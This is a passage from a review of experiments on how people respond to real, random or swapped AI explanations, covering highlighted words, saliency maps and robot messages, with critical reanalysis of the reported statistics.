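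People who made smaller errors in the Social Security test also rated the explanations as more helpful (r = −0.32 between error and rating). Shymanski and colleagues conclude that such ratings reflect how well users did rather than how good the explanation was. This is plausible because participants saw their errors and bonuses throughout the test and filled in the survey afterwards. But the same correlation would appear if some people learned more from the explanations than others and knew it.

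The test without help therefore revealed a difference between the groups that measuring satisfaction did not. However, no participant had to recognise an empty explanation. The test also does not measure whether explanations are faithful, because the researchers wrote the chess explanations themselves, and a player could learn to spot forks from them even if they did not reflect why the program chose its move.

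### Reasons people could not check

Learners at least find out whether they chose the right move. In an emergency, people may have to act on a reason before they can find out whether it is true. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, adapted the photocopier requests for a robot in a simulated office. Online participants first followed the robot to a meeting room, and on the way it led them in a pointless figure eight around some cubicles. Then an alarm went off. A crowd of animated figures ran to the left, while the robot pointed to the right and displayed one of four messages to about 60 people each:

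| Message | Followed the robot |
|---|---|
| No message (from an earlier experiment) | 12% |
| "Excuse me, would you like to follow me?" | 22% |
| The same, "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| The same, "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| The same, "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

The paper's results do not establish the claim in its abstract that explanations increase following even if they are uninformative. The fair comparison for "because I am a robot" is the same request without a reason, and the rates of following differed by 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −12 to 18. The 13-point difference from no message was also not significant, and that baseline came from different participants at another time. Nayyar and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that the effect of uninformative messages remains open.

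The claim about the closest exit was the most specific message in the experiment and the most persuasive, and it did better than the bare request (p = 0.018). It was also misleading, because the two exits were equally far away. Participants couldn't measure the distances, and their only evidence about the robot's sense of direction was the figure eight.

*Explanatory machine learning for justified trust in human-AI collaboration* (Göbel, Niessen and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to showing what changes when people can check a reason, although none of its three experiments included a placebo explanation. In the experiments, 61, 33 and 73 German students archived theses in a mock university library. An assistant called Dare2Del made twelve suggestions to delete a file, and gave a reason for half of them, for instance that someone had saved the file twice.

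In the first experiment, students couldn't look at the stored files. The correlations that Göbel and colleagues report imply that students accepted about 64% of the suggestions with a reason and 8% of those without. The reasons did not raise students' trust in the assistant, and trust fell during the session. This resembles the result from the maths website, where clicks increased but trust did not.

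In the other two experiments, students could open the folder and check the reasons, for example by looking for a second copy of a file. These students accepted most suggestions even without a reason (roughly 66% and 60%), and accepted more with one (74% and 76%). Reasons raised the assistant's credibility in both experiments, but trust rose significantly only in the third, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Göbel and colleagues conclude that reasons build trust when people can verify them. The results fit this conclusion, but the researchers did not randomly assign students to a version with or without the folder. The experiments also had different participants and partly different reasons, and either difference could have affected trust.

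The content of the reasons also mattered. In the second experiment, students were much more willing to delete a file if the assistant said it was a duplicate. They were less willing if it said that the thesis came from a foreign university outside the library network than if it gave no reason at all. The students evidently read the reasons and found the second one unconvincing.

Students opened the folder for about 70% of suggestions, which suggests that many people will check a reason when checking is easy. In the third experiment, they opened it slightly less often when the assistant gave a reason, which Göbel and colleagues interpret as a sign of trust. Skipping the check did no harm because the reasons were always true, but it would have led students to lose a file if the reason had been false.

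## Randomly highlighted words in fake reviews and offensive tweets

When an explanation highlights words in a text, people can judge whether those words look relevant to the label. Two research teams highlighted words at random to test whether people do this. Lai and Tan's participants read hotel reviews and followed the classifier more often with random highlighting than with none. In a later experiment with tweets, random highlighting lowered people's trust in a mediocre classifier.

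### Blue words in hotel reviews

Lai and Tan recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. They showed each version of the screen to 80 workers in the United States. Each worker saw three practice reviews with the answers and then judged 20 reviews as genuine or deceptive. Workers earned five cents per review and another two cents for each correct answer. Every version covered the same 320 reviews.

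| What workers saw | Followed the label | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Review only | – | 51.1% |
| Review and label | at most 66% (estimate) | 61.9% |
| Review, label and random highlighting | 73.4% | at least 67% (estimate) |
| Review, label and real highlighting | 78.7% | 72.5% |

The two estimates follow from the other figures. Workers judge correctly when they follow a right label or reject a wrong one, and the classifier is right 87% of the time. If they follow right and wrong labels at the same rate f, then

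accuracy = 0.87 × f + 0.13 × (1 − f)

An accuracy of 61.9% implies a follow rate of 66% if workers followed right and wrong labels equally often. Lai and Tan found that workers followed right labels somewhat more often, so the true rate is a little lower. If the gap were ten points, the rate would be 63%.

By the same subtraction, highlighting random words raised the follow rate by at least 7 points, and choosing the words by weight instead of by chance raised it by 5 more. So more than half of the gain from real highlighting also appeared with random words. Someone judging 20 reviews would follow about one and a half more labels with random highlighting than with none, and about two and a half more with real highlighting.

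Lai and Tan take the 5-point difference as evidence that the real highlighting had an effect beyond placebo. They report p < 0.001, which is about what a test would give if it treated all 1,600 judgements in each group as independent. But each worker made 20 of those judgements, and some people are more inclined to follow a machine than others. If workers' underlying follow rates had a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.8 points and p would be about 0.06. The effect of having any highlighting is larger and would still be significant.

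Even if the 5 points are real, the highlighting did not clearly help workers reject the classifier's mistakes. A follow rate of 78.7% and an accuracy of 72.5% imply that workers with real highlighting followed about 79% of the right labels and 74% of the wrong ones. Workers followed right labels more often than wrong ones in all five versions that included a label, but the difference was significant in only two, which included random highlighting but not real highlighting.

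Random highlighting also made people more accurate, from about 62% to at least 67%. On their own, the workers were barely more accurate than chance, so anything that persuaded them to follow the 87% accurate classifier improved their results, whether or not it reflected how the classifier worked.

Workers had little basis for judging the highlighted words. Lai and Tan did not show whether a word counted towards "genuine" or "deceptive", because this would have revealed the label in the versions that withheld it. Highlighting without a label raised accuracy only slightly above the unaided 51.1%, and Lai and Tan suspect that the practice reviews caused that gain. One practice review was the deceptive one with the repeated "my", and a worker described looking for the same pattern afterwards. Lai and Tan suggested tutorials that teach people what such words indicate.

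Workers responded similarly to accuracy figures. Telling them the classifier's true accuracy of 87% raised their own accuracy to 74.6%. In a further test, Lai and Tan claimed that the classifier was right only 70%, 60% or 50% of the time. Workers were more likely to follow its label with any of these claims than with no figure, even though 50% is no better than chance. When Lai and Tan added that 50% "means that it is correct 5 out of 10 times", the follow rate dropped by about 10% and was no longer significantly different from the rate with no figure.

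Following a classifier with 50% accuracy would not have made these workers less accurate, since they were doing no better than chance themselves. But the claim gave them no reason to follow it *more* than a classifier of unknown accuracy. The drop after the plainer wording suggests that many had not understood what 50% meant. Some may likewise have taken the random shading as a sign that the system had done some analysis, without asking what the shaded words had to do with lying.

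Others may have found the highlighting silly and followed the label anyway. In their exit survey, Lai and Tan asked whether "hints" had influenced people's decisions, but they counted the label as a hint, so the answers don't show what people thought of the highlighted words. In the terms used earlier, the experiment measured whether people adjusted, but not whether they noticed. People adjusted in the wrong direction, relying more on the advice when it came with a random explanation.

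### Red and green words in tweets

The experiment with tweets included both a questionnaire and a measure of behaviour. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) asked people to imagine that they managed social media for a company with customers aged 15 to 20 and had to pick out offensive tweets. Each participant sorted 15 tweets alone, then sorted 15 tweets described as "very similar" with a classifier's help. Both sets contained the same tweets, so the researchers could see which answers changed.

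Three classifiers labelled the tweets. The best was a neural network that was right 97% of the time. The middle one checked whether a tweet had more words typical of offensive tweets or of harmless ones, and was right 76% of the time. For the worst, the researchers trained the neural network on reversed labels, so that it called offensive tweets harmless and vice versa, and was right only 3% of the time.

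Each classifier came with faithful, random or no highlighting. The tweets averaged about 15 words, and the highlighting coloured four of them, red if the label was "offensive" and green if it was "not offensive". To check the faithful highlighting, the researchers deleted everything except the four highlighted words and ran the classifier again. It produced the same label at least 97% of the time, compared with about three-quarters of the time for four random words. Guessing would match half the time, so the random words still carried some information.

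After exclusions, 286 people remained, about 30 for each of the nine combinations. They filled in a 19-item trust questionnaire on a five-point scale. Papenmeier (2019), in *Trust in automated decision making*, her master's thesis on the same experiment, gives the averages in more detail:

| Accuracy of the classifier | No highlighting | Random | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.00 | 2.68 | 2.68 |
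| 76% | 2.63 | 2.21 | 2.63 |
| 3% | 2.02 | 1.95 | 1.92 |

For the middle classifier, random highlighting lowered trust by 0.42 points compared with no highlighting, and trust was 0.42 points higher with faithful highlighting than with random. Trust was therefore the same with faithful highlighting as with none, so an experiment without the random group would have shown no effect from highlighting.

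For the best classifier, highlighting lowered trust by about 0.3 points, whether the highlighted words were faithful or random. This drop is less certain than the gap between random and faithful highlighting for the middle classifier. T-tests on the published averages give p-values of about 0.01 for the drop and about 0.001 for the gap, and nine groups allow 36 pairwise comparisons, some of which could reach 0.01 by chance.

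Faithful and random highlighting tied for the best classifier, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.2 to 0.2 points, so there could still be a small difference. The gap seems to have been larger for the middle classifier, though. The difference between the two gaps is again 0.42 points, with a confidence interval from about 0.1 to 0.75.

Papenmeier and colleagues attribute the pattern to mismatched expectations. People assume that a machine judges a tweet roughly as they would, and lose trust when they see evidence otherwise. A nearly perfect classifier without highlighting gives them nothing to object to. Highlighting reveals which words it used, and these can look strange even when the highlighting is faithful, because the network learned them from statistics without knowing what an insult is. People using the middle classifier with random highlighting had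 two reasons for disappointment: three or four wrong labels and highlighted words that made no sense. Faithful highlighting gave people some idea of why the classifier went wrong.

This is plausible, but the researchers thought of it after seeing the results, and it does not explain well why random words were no worse than faithful ones for the best classifier. Perhaps people who see one right label after another stop looking at the words. Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2022) returned to the relationship between trust, accuracy and explanations in *It's Complicated*.

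Participants also rated how well they understood the system. For the middle classifier, the average was 3.8 out of 5 with faithful highlighting, 3.7 with none and 2.9 with random highlighting. The 0.9-point gap between faithful and random highlighting is the closest either experiment came to measuring whether people noticed a problem with the explanations. Random words seem to have made people less sure that they understood the classifier, whereas an empty sentence in the diet app had left people feeling that they understood the algorithm. However, no participant had to say what was wrong with the highlighting, and people with no explanation felt they understood the classifier about as well as those with a faithful one.

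Such ratings may not measure how predictable a classifier is. The worst classifier was as predictable as the best one, since anyone who reversed its labels would be right 97% of the time, but participants gave it about 2 out of 5 for predictability, compared with about 3 for the best. Faithful highlighting didn't help, although it would presumably have put insults in green and so hinted that the classifier had picked out the right words but assigned the wrong label. The highlighting hardly mattered because participants had just sorted these tweets themselves, and seeing nearly every clear case labelled the opposite way was enough to put them off.

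### Who changed their answers

Papenmeier and colleagues measured trust through behaviour, by counting how often people first labelled a tweet correctly and then switched to the classifier's wrong label, probably because they trusted the classifier. They divided the number of these switches by the number of chances to make one. For the best classifier, the rates were 36% with faithful highlighting, 17% with random highlighting and 6% with none.

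These results appear to conflict with the questionnaire, in which people reported the most trust in the best classifier when it had no highlighting. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that participants followed labels mindlessly, like the people in the photocopier study, and started thinking only when they reached the questionnaire. They also conclude that the truthfulness of the highlighting influenced what people did but not what they reported.

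But the best classifier made too few mistakes to support either idea. At 97% accuracy, a person who sees 15 tweets will see about half a wrong label on average. Papenmeier reports that 54 of the 96 people who used this classifier saw at least one wrong label, and seven of them switched to it. Some of the 54 had made the same mistake as the classifier in the first round and so could not switch to it. Without them, the three percentages correspond to 4 of 11 people with faithful highlighting, 2 of 12 with random highlighting and 1 of 17 with none.

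Fisher's exact test gives p of about 0.37 for faithful versus random highlighting and 0.06 for faithful versus no highlighting. If one person with faithful highlighting had kept their answer, the share who switched would have been 27% instead of 36%. The participants also shared ten sets of tweets, so the switches concerned only a handful of tweets, and one hard-to-classify tweet could have affected several people. Papenmeier warns that the figures should be treated with caution, and the later paper calls the measure ambiguous.

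The middle classifier made about three and a half mistakes per person, so the same measure is much steadier for it. With faithful highlighting, people switched to a wrong label in 12% of the cases where they could have done so, compared with 11% with random highlighting and 9% with none. Random highlighting had lowered their trust and their sense of understanding, but it did not protect them from adopting the classifier's mistakes.

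Switching to a wrong label is only one of the ways in which people could respond. They could also correct a mistake of their own by taking over a right label, or abandon a right answer even though the classifier agreed with it. These choices came up far more often. The thesis gives enough rates and totals to recover the counts, shown here for the best and middle classifiers together:

| What people did | No highlighting | Random | Faithful |
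|---|---|---|---|
| Were wrong at first, switched to a right label | 51 of 165 (31%) | 39 of 184 (21%) | 54 of 175 (31%) |
| Were right at first, switched to a wrong label | 8 of 93 (9%) | 11 of 96 (11%) | 14 of 97 (14%) |
| Were right at first, switched although the label agreed | 10 of 670 (1.5%) | 23 of 622 (3.7%) | 8 of 641 (1.2%) |

People shown random highlighting accepted correct labels about 10 percentage points less often than the other two groups, and abandoned correct answers more than twice as often. If every answer were independent, both differences would be significant (p is about 0.02 and 0.001, against the other two groups combined). But each person gave several answers, and the comparison was chosen after the fact, so these results are somewhat less certain than the p-values suggest. The rates in the published paper differ slightly from those in the thesis, but in both versions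 people shown random highlighting were the least likely to accept a correct label from either the best or the middle classifier.

If these differences are real, people reacted to the random highlighting in a way that made their answers worse, because they relied less on the classifier when it was right and did no better when it was wrong.

### Judging an insult and judging a lie

Random highlighting increased people's reliance on advice about hotel reviews. For tweets, it lowered their trust and perhaps also their reliance. The most likely explanation is that people can judge whether a tweet is offensive but not whether a review is fake.

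In Lai and Tan's experiment, workers without help were right 51.1% of the time. Counts from the tweet experiment imply that its participants were right about 79% of the time in the first round, before they saw any labels. The researchers had made the task easier by using only tweets on which at least three annotators all agreed. Participants were therefore slightly more accurate than the middle classifier and had good reason to think they could judge its output.

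Someone who can recognise an insult also knows roughly which words make a tweet insulting. Suppose a classifier labels the tweet "you are an idiot and so is your whole team" as "offensive". If the explanation shows "are", "and", "is" and "team" in red but leaves "idiot" black, a reader can tell that something is wrong without knowing anything about the classifier. The colour makes this easier, because marking words in red implies that they are offensive.

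If the random shading in a hotel review falls on "we", "the", "desk" and "morning", a reader who doesn't know how fake reviews differ from real ones cannot rule these words out. The real signals look no more sensible. For example, the classifier treated "my" as evidence of deception. Readers who assume the classifier can detect patterns too subtle for people may even take the odd words as a sign of its accuracy. The blue shading also did not show whether a word counted towards "real" or "fake", so readers had no definite claim to disagree with.

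This account makes sense of the main results, but neither team tested it, and their experiments differ in many other ways:

| | Hotel reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Main measure | How often people followed the label | Trust questionnaire |
| First answer before seeing the label | No | Yes |
| Bonus for correct answers | Yes | None reported |
| Highlighted words | Ten, in shades of blue | Four, in red or green |
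| Accuracy of the classifier | 87% | 97%, 76% or 3% |

Any of these could have contributed. For instance, people tend to stick to an answer they have already given, which may have made the tweet readers more critical of the classifier. Trust and reliance can also move in opposite directions in the same experiment, as they may have done on the maths website. Lai and Tan's workers might have reported less trust in the labels shown with random highlights if someone had asked them.

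The results for the best classifier also don't fit this explanation well. Its users could judge the tweets just as well as the other participants, yet they reported the same trust with random highlighting as with faithful highlighting. They seemed less willing to accept its correct labels when the highlighting was random (22 of 104 opportunities, against 32 of 105 with faithful highlighting), but that difference could easily be due to chance. A better test would keep the screen, the classifier's accuracy and the questions the same and vary only how well people can do the task, perhaps by showing one group clear insults and another borderline remarks. If the explanation is right, random highlighting should reduce trust more in the first group than in the second.

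### Sensible-looking words and human-looking words

The random words highlighted in the tweets were generally less plausible than the faithful ones, so the readers may have reacted only to how odd the highlighting looked. Papenmeier and colleagues acknowledge this and call for a test of highlighting that looks meaningful but does not reflect the classifier.

A programmer could easily produce such highlighting by listing insults and colouring any that appear in a tweet, whatever the classifier had used. Suppose the classifier had learned to label tweets "offensive" when they mention another user, because the offensive tweets in its training data often did. Readers would see "idiot" in red and notice nothing wrong. Faithful highlighting would put the mentioned user's name in red, which would look like a mistake, so readers who trusted their own sense of what is offensive would prefer the unfaithful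 version.

The same problem affects a test modelled on Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a person tries to tell from written answers whether they are dealing with a human or a machine. In the version for explanations, people see highlighted texts and guess whether a human or a program chose the words. The program passes if they do no better than chance. This is worth testing because people may trust a wrong label too much if its explanation looks like something a human would write.

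But readers cannot tell whether highlighted words are faithful just from knowing who chose them. A human annotator highlights the words in a tweet that they find insulting, and the classifier may have used something else. A program can highlight the words with the largest weights, which is faithful by design, or it can pick words at random.

Suppose a participant sees 50 tweets highlighted by people and 50 highlighted faithfully by a program, and correctly identifies the source of each. If they assume that human-looking highlights show how the classifier chose its label, they will reject all 50 faithful explanations and accept all 50 human ones, even where the highlighted words played no part in the label. A participant who couldn't tell the sources apart would reject fewer of the faithful explanations.

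## Image highlights that miss the face, the animal or the action

People need less knowledge to spot a wrong highlight in a photograph than in text, where they need some idea of which words matter. If a program estimates a person's age and its saliency map marks the wall behind them, anyone can see that the map misses the face. Off-target image highlights should therefore be among the easiest bad explanations to notice, which makes them useful for studying what people do after noticing one.

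### Guessing ages from photographs

In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) asked 1,058 online workers each to guess the ages of people in about ten photographs, and promised to double the pay of the best guessers. They chose the photographs so that a neural network had been more accurate than earlier human guessers on half of them and less accurate on the other half. Most participants saw the network's estimate before guessing. The same network made all the estimates, so they were equally good whatever explanation came with them.

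Chu and colleagues made the real saliency maps from that network using integrated gradients, a method that fades the picture in from a blank one and adds up how strongly each pixel affects the output along the way. The maps mostly marked the eyes, mouth, nose and lines on the face.

To produce faulty maps, Chu and colleagues trained a second network on photographs altered so that the area around the face was darkest for the youngest people and brightest for the oldest. This network learned to use the background as well as the face, and its maps often marked both. Participants saw these maps next to the first network's estimates, so each map explained a different model from the one that made the estimate. A program made the random maps without using any model, by picking a point near the edge of the picture and scattering 50 blurred spots around it.

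| What participants saw | Average error in years | Gap to the estimate, against estimate alone | Rating of the maps (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 | – | – |
| Estimate alone | 8.4 | – | – |
| Estimate and real map | 8.0 | −0.4 (−1.1 to 0.4) | 5.37 |
| Estimate and the other network's map | 8.5 | +0.5 (−0.4 to 1.2) | 5.05 |
| Estimate and random map | 8.7 | +0.5 (−0.3 to 1.5) | 4.71 |

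The third column gives the change in the gap, in years, between a participant's guess and the network's estimate, with 95% confidence intervals. This gap measures reliance, though Chu and colleagues call it "trust", and a smaller gap means that people stayed closer to the network's advice. Seeing the estimate made people's guesses nearly two years more accurate. The kind of map did not significantly affect their accuracy or reliance.

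The ratings are surprisingly high for spots scattered around the edge of a photograph, but the survey question asked both how easy the explanations were to understand and whether they seemed reasonable. A participant who could easily see that a map was marking the wall, but thought that unreasonable, had no clear way to answer. Real maps also scored 0.66 points higher than random ones. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is typical for a seven-point scale, that gap would be nearly three standard errors. So people probably did notice some difference, though many still gave the random maps a favourable score.

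Their comments support this. One person shown random maps gave the estimates little weight because "it looked like the model was picking inaccurate locations". Another wrote that the model recognised faces poorly, but "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it". Someone who saw the second network's maps called them "totally out of whack, like on the wall". Only a few people with those maps said they used them to decide when to follow the estimate, for example by dismissing it if the highlight wasn't near the neck, eyes or mouth.

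The person who "sort of went with it" made a good decision, because the network's average error on these photographs was 8.5 years, against 10.0 for people working alone, and the random maps did not make its estimates worse. Chu and colleagues had told participants how well the model performed and suspected that this might have reassured them, so they repeated the two faulty-map conditions without the accuracy information. They expected the faulty maps to hurt accuracy more this time, but the average errors were 8.2 years with the second network's maps and 8.0 with random ones, the same as with real maps and accuracy information.

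### What the age experiment leaves open

Chu and colleagues conclude that the quality of the explanations was unimportant, but their intervals are too wide to support that. As they acknowledge, random maps could have pushed people's guesses up to 1.48 years further from the estimate, which is about 40% of the 3.7-year baseline gap in their regression. Their sample gave them a 93% chance of detecting a one-year difference in average error, so they could easily have missed a half-year difference.

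The comparison of random maps with real ones comes even closer to showing an effect. The two estimates in the table differ by 0.9 years. The published intervals imply a standard error of roughly 0.4 years for this difference, which gives an interval from about 0.1 to 1.7 years. Chu and colleagues found no significant difference between any pair of maps, and one result of this size is weak evidence when several pairs are compared. But the data fit a moderate loss of reliance at least as well as they fit no loss.

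People's reactions to random maps also seemed to depend on how accurate the network's estimate was. When the estimate was fairly accurate, random maps hardly changed the gap (by 0.0 years among accurate guessers and 0.4 among inaccurate ones). When it was inaccurate, the gap grew by 1.0 and 1.4 years respectively. None of these changes was significant after correction, and Chu and colleagues grouped the guesses partly by the accuracy of the participant's final guess, which the map may have influenced. The results therefore don't establish that a bad map makes people more willing to reject a bad estimate.

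Even the real maps gave people little information they could use. When participants saw a real map without the estimate, their average error was 9.7 years, barely better than with the photograph alone. A person who knows that the network used the wrinkles around someone's eyes still can't tell whether to answer 44 or 54. In another version, Chu and colleagues showed no map but presented the network as "Pat", a friendly cartoon robot who "isn't perfect". The average error was again 8.0 years. If people can do as well with this introduction as with a real explanation, replacing the explanation with a random one can't make them much less accurate.

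### Boxes on cats, dogs and grass

The students in the 2019 experiment by Nourani and colleagues had an easier task, and they reacted more clearly to bad highlights. Sixty students looked at 40 photographs in a laboratory, each labelled "cat" or "dog", supposedly by a classifier, though none existed. Depending on the group, 38 or 28 of the labels were right. Some students saw only the labels. Others also saw red boxes, either over distinctive features such as eyes, ears and paws or over the background and nondescript patches of fur. Nourani and colleagues drew the boxes by hand and tested them on 14 other people, then revised or dropped any that did not look as sensible or as senseless as intended.

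The students then saw 50 new photographs without labels or boxes, predicted whether the classifier would get each one right, and estimated its accuracy as a percentage. Those who had seen off-target boxes expected significantly fewer correct labels than those who had seen sensible boxes or none. Their accuracy estimates were also lower than those of the group without boxes, but not significantly different from those of the group with sensible boxes. Sensible boxes did not raise either measure above the level without boxes.

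This is good evidence that the students noticed. They also rated the off-target boxes as much worse explanations (p < 0.001). It is less clear that they misjudged the classifier's accuracy, because the main measure concerned new photographs. A classifier that recognises dogs by the grass they stand on may do well on 40 photographs and then fail on a dog lying on a sofa. If the students believed the boxes showed what the classifier used, it was reasonable for them to expect more failures. Nourani and colleagues describe these lower expectations as underestimates because anyone can tell a cat from a dog, so the students had just seen the classifier succeed or fail 40 times, whatever the boxes showed. The percentage question was a fairer test of how they remembered that record, and the evidence from it was weaker.

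These results are compatible with those from the age experiment, because the two teams measured different things. The students estimated how often the classifier would be right, but didn't need its help to recognise a cat. People in the age experiment needed help with their guesses, and some used the model's even though they had found its maps silly.

### When the background is the real reason

Nourani and colleagues note that a senseless-looking box around a patch of grass is faithful if the classifier actually uses that patch. Their own boxes were neither faithful nor unfaithful, because there was no classifier for them to describe.

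Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested people on a classifier of this kind. It was supposed to distinguish huskies from wolves but relied on the background, such as snow or grass. In each of three rounds, participants first studied photographs with the classifier's outputs, and most also saw saliency maps. They then predicted its output for new photographs, without maps. About 30 people saw each type of map.

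As a control, Colin and colleagues gave one group maps of whatever stands out visually in a photograph, computed without using the classifier. In the last round, this group predicted 61.4% of the classifier's outputs correctly, compared with 62.9% for people who saw no maps and 84.1% for people who saw maps from GradCAM, the most helpful method. People could work out the classifier's rule from highlights on the snow, so anyone who dismissed those highlights as broken because they missed the animal would have ignored the most useful information on the screen.

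*Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a later account of these experiments, suggests that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The original scores support this only loosely. Averaged over the three rounds, the control maps made people about 5% less accurate than no maps for the dogs and wolves and 6% less accurate for photographs that included many of a classifier's mistakes, but 2% more accurate on a third task, with leaves. The faithful maps did not always help either. None of the six methods that Colin and colleagues tried did better than no map for the photographs that included many of the classifier's mistakes.

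People who notice a strange highlight may still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people to act as testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers looked at photographs of dogs with a classifier's breed labels and saliency maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the classifier for sale. One classifier had learned to rely on backgrounds, and most testers said that its maps did not highlight what they had expected. Some testers still recommended it, though its median ratings were 2, 2 and 3, depending on the mapping method, compared with 4, 4 and 3 for a sound classifier.

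The testers were firmer when they could see wrong labels. They gave a classifier trained on partly mislabelled photographs median ratings of 1, 2 and 1, and overwhelmingly cited the labels as their reason. Adebayo and colleagues say this may be because participants knew something about dog breeds, and that people without such knowledge of the subject might rely more on the maps.

The right response to a highlight on the background thus depends on whether the highlight is faithful. Adebayo and colleagues' testers saw maps from the classifier they were judging, so any who dismissed an odd map as broken and approved the classifier ignored a real warning. The age guessers saw maps that were unrelated to the estimates. If they concluded from an odd map that the model was relying on the wall, and rejected a good estimate as a result, the map misled them. A person looking at one photograph and one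 map cannot tell whether the map is faithful, and clinicians reading a highlighted scan may face the same problem.

An explanation that faithfully shows a model's flaw can still be a poor reason to reject a particular output. Suppose 95 of every 100 husky photographs show snow, and the classifier labels those correctly and the other five wrongly. A user who can't recognise a husky and overrules the classifier whenever the map marks the snow will turn 95 right answers into wrong ones. Accepting the labels on snowy photographs and not using the classifier where there is no snow would be more sensible. To do that, the user has to believe the odd-looking map and think about what it implies for other photographs.

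### The wrong moment in a cooking video

Swapped explanations distinguish these possibilities better than hand-drawn boxes, because the experimenter knows they don't belong to the case on the screen. *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2020) used them in an experiment with 160 online workers and a working system that answers questions about cooking videos.

A typical question was whether the person in the video cut the orange on the plate. The system answered yes or no, marked the relevant stretches of the video under the progress bar, and listed the most likely actions, objects and locations in them. For one group, Nourani and colleagues replaced these details with ones the system had generated for other questions, after checking that the replacements were not helpful. Another group saw the system's answers without explanations, and another worked without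 AI. Everyone answered 20 questions, 16 of which the system got right, and learned the correct answer after each.

People with genuine explanations agreed with the system most, people without explanations agreed about 80% of the time, and people with swapped explanations agreed least. All of these differences were significant. The swapped explanations pointed to the wrong parts of the video, and people who saw them made more mistakes than people without explanations or people without any AI, even though the system was right 80% of the time.

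Nourani and colleagues argue that the swapped explanations made people distrust the system and reject its correct answers. If so, people detected the bad explanations but adjusted in a way that harmed them, as readers may have done with randomly highlighted words in tweets. The ratings give this account some support. People called the swapped explanations useful less often than the genuine ones, but the difference was only just significant (p of about 0.04). It was a little under half a standard deviation, which is modest given that the swapped explanations belonged to different questions.

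But the same results could arise without any distrust. Suppose the system correctly answers that the person cut the orange, but the swapped explanation marks a moment when the person is washing a vegetable. A participant clicks on that stretch, sees no orange and answers no. The participant disagrees with the system because they believed its explanation and looked in the wrong place. Two other results fit this account. People with swapped explanations worked faster than those with none, as they would if they watched only the marked stretches. They also did not think the system was less accurate, since neither their predictions of its future performance nor their percentage estimates differed significantly from those of the other groups.

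Both may have happened, to different people or on different questions. Nourani and colleagues could have told them apart by keeping the swapped list of actions and objects but removing the marked stretches. If people still rejected correct answers, distrust would be the more likely cause. The experiment is strong evidence that swapped explanations can do harm, but much weaker evidence that people recognised them as wrong.

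Researchers have also studied the effect of mistakes that people can check against a picture. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) concerns classifiers that first detect features with names people understand, then use those features to choose a label. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers recorded which of six features the classifier had got wrong in each of a set of bird photographs, and tested whether these errors reduced people's trust in it. They found only a small effect, but no photograph had more than two errors, and they considered the analysis too small to settle the question.

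### Telling explanations of right and wrong answers apart

All of these experiments compare groups of people who saw different explanations. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested this more directly by asking people to judge from an explanation whether the output was correct. It included 19 small studies, each with 50 online workers, using photographs of birds and everyday objects.

Kim and colleagues tested four kinds of explanation. GradCAM produces a heat map of the regions that contributed to an output. BagNet is a classifier that scores small patches of the image separately and adds up the scores, so its heat map shows the calculation directly. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare parts of the photograph with patches from their training photographs. The researchers left out species and object names so that participants would have to use the explanations instead of their own knowledge.

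In the simpler task, people saw one output at a time with its explanation and said whether they thought the output was correct:

| Images and method | Believed when right | Believed when wrong | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 |
| Birds, BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 |
| Birds, ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 |
| Birds, ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 |
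| Objects, GradCAM | 70.8% | 55.2% | 15.6 |
| Objects, BagNet | 66.0% | 64.4% | 1.6 |

On average, people believed 60% of the wrong outputs. The last column shows how well they told right outputs from wrong ones. If we treat the two groups of judgements as independent, each difference has a standard error of about 5 to 7 points, so the three smallest could easily be due to chance. The three largest probably reflect real information in the explanations. Even with a difference of 19.6 points, people would judge only about 60% of outputs correctly if right and wrong outputs were equally common.

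Kim and colleagues attribute the high rates of belief to confirmation bias and conclude that explanations create trust even in wrong outputs. Their design can't establish this, because it had no group without explanations. They understandably left that group out, because a photograph with no label and no explanation would have given people nothing to judge. But people might say a computer is right about 60% of the time whatever it shows them, in which case the explanations would not have created the belief.

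Their main task avoids this problem by showing participants four possible answers for the same photograph, each with its own explanation, and asking them to pick the correct one. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. When the classifier had identified the bird correctly, participants picked the right answer 71.2% of the time with GradCAM, 54.5% with ProtoPNet, 45.6% with BagNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree. When the classifier was wrong, they succeeded 26.4% of the time with GradCAM, about the same as guessing, and 32.0% with BagNet.

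GradCAM's maps may still have been faithful. Kim and colleagues also asked people which of the four answers the classifier had chosen, and for the wrongly identified birds, 53.6% of the answers with GradCAM were correct. People could often tell which answer the classifier favoured without being able to tell that it was wrong. Even a faithful explanation may not help them spot a mistake, because it shows how the classifier reached its answer, and the heat map can look neat when the classifier is confidently wrong.

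BagNet is the more worrying case because its explanations are faithful by construction, yet people still had trouble using them. BagNet always chooses the answer with the strongest heat map, so participants could in principle have identified its choice by looking for the map with the most red and the least blue. They picked it 50.4% of the time when the classifier was right about the bird and 30.0% when it was wrong. Kim and colleagues think the maps for the leading answers looked too much alike.

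The ProtoTree classifier's similarity scores for pairs of image patches had almost no relation to people's ratings of the same pairs (a correlation of 0.06). Two patches that the classifier treats as a close match may look unrelated to a person, who could reasonably mistake an accurate report of the match for an error.

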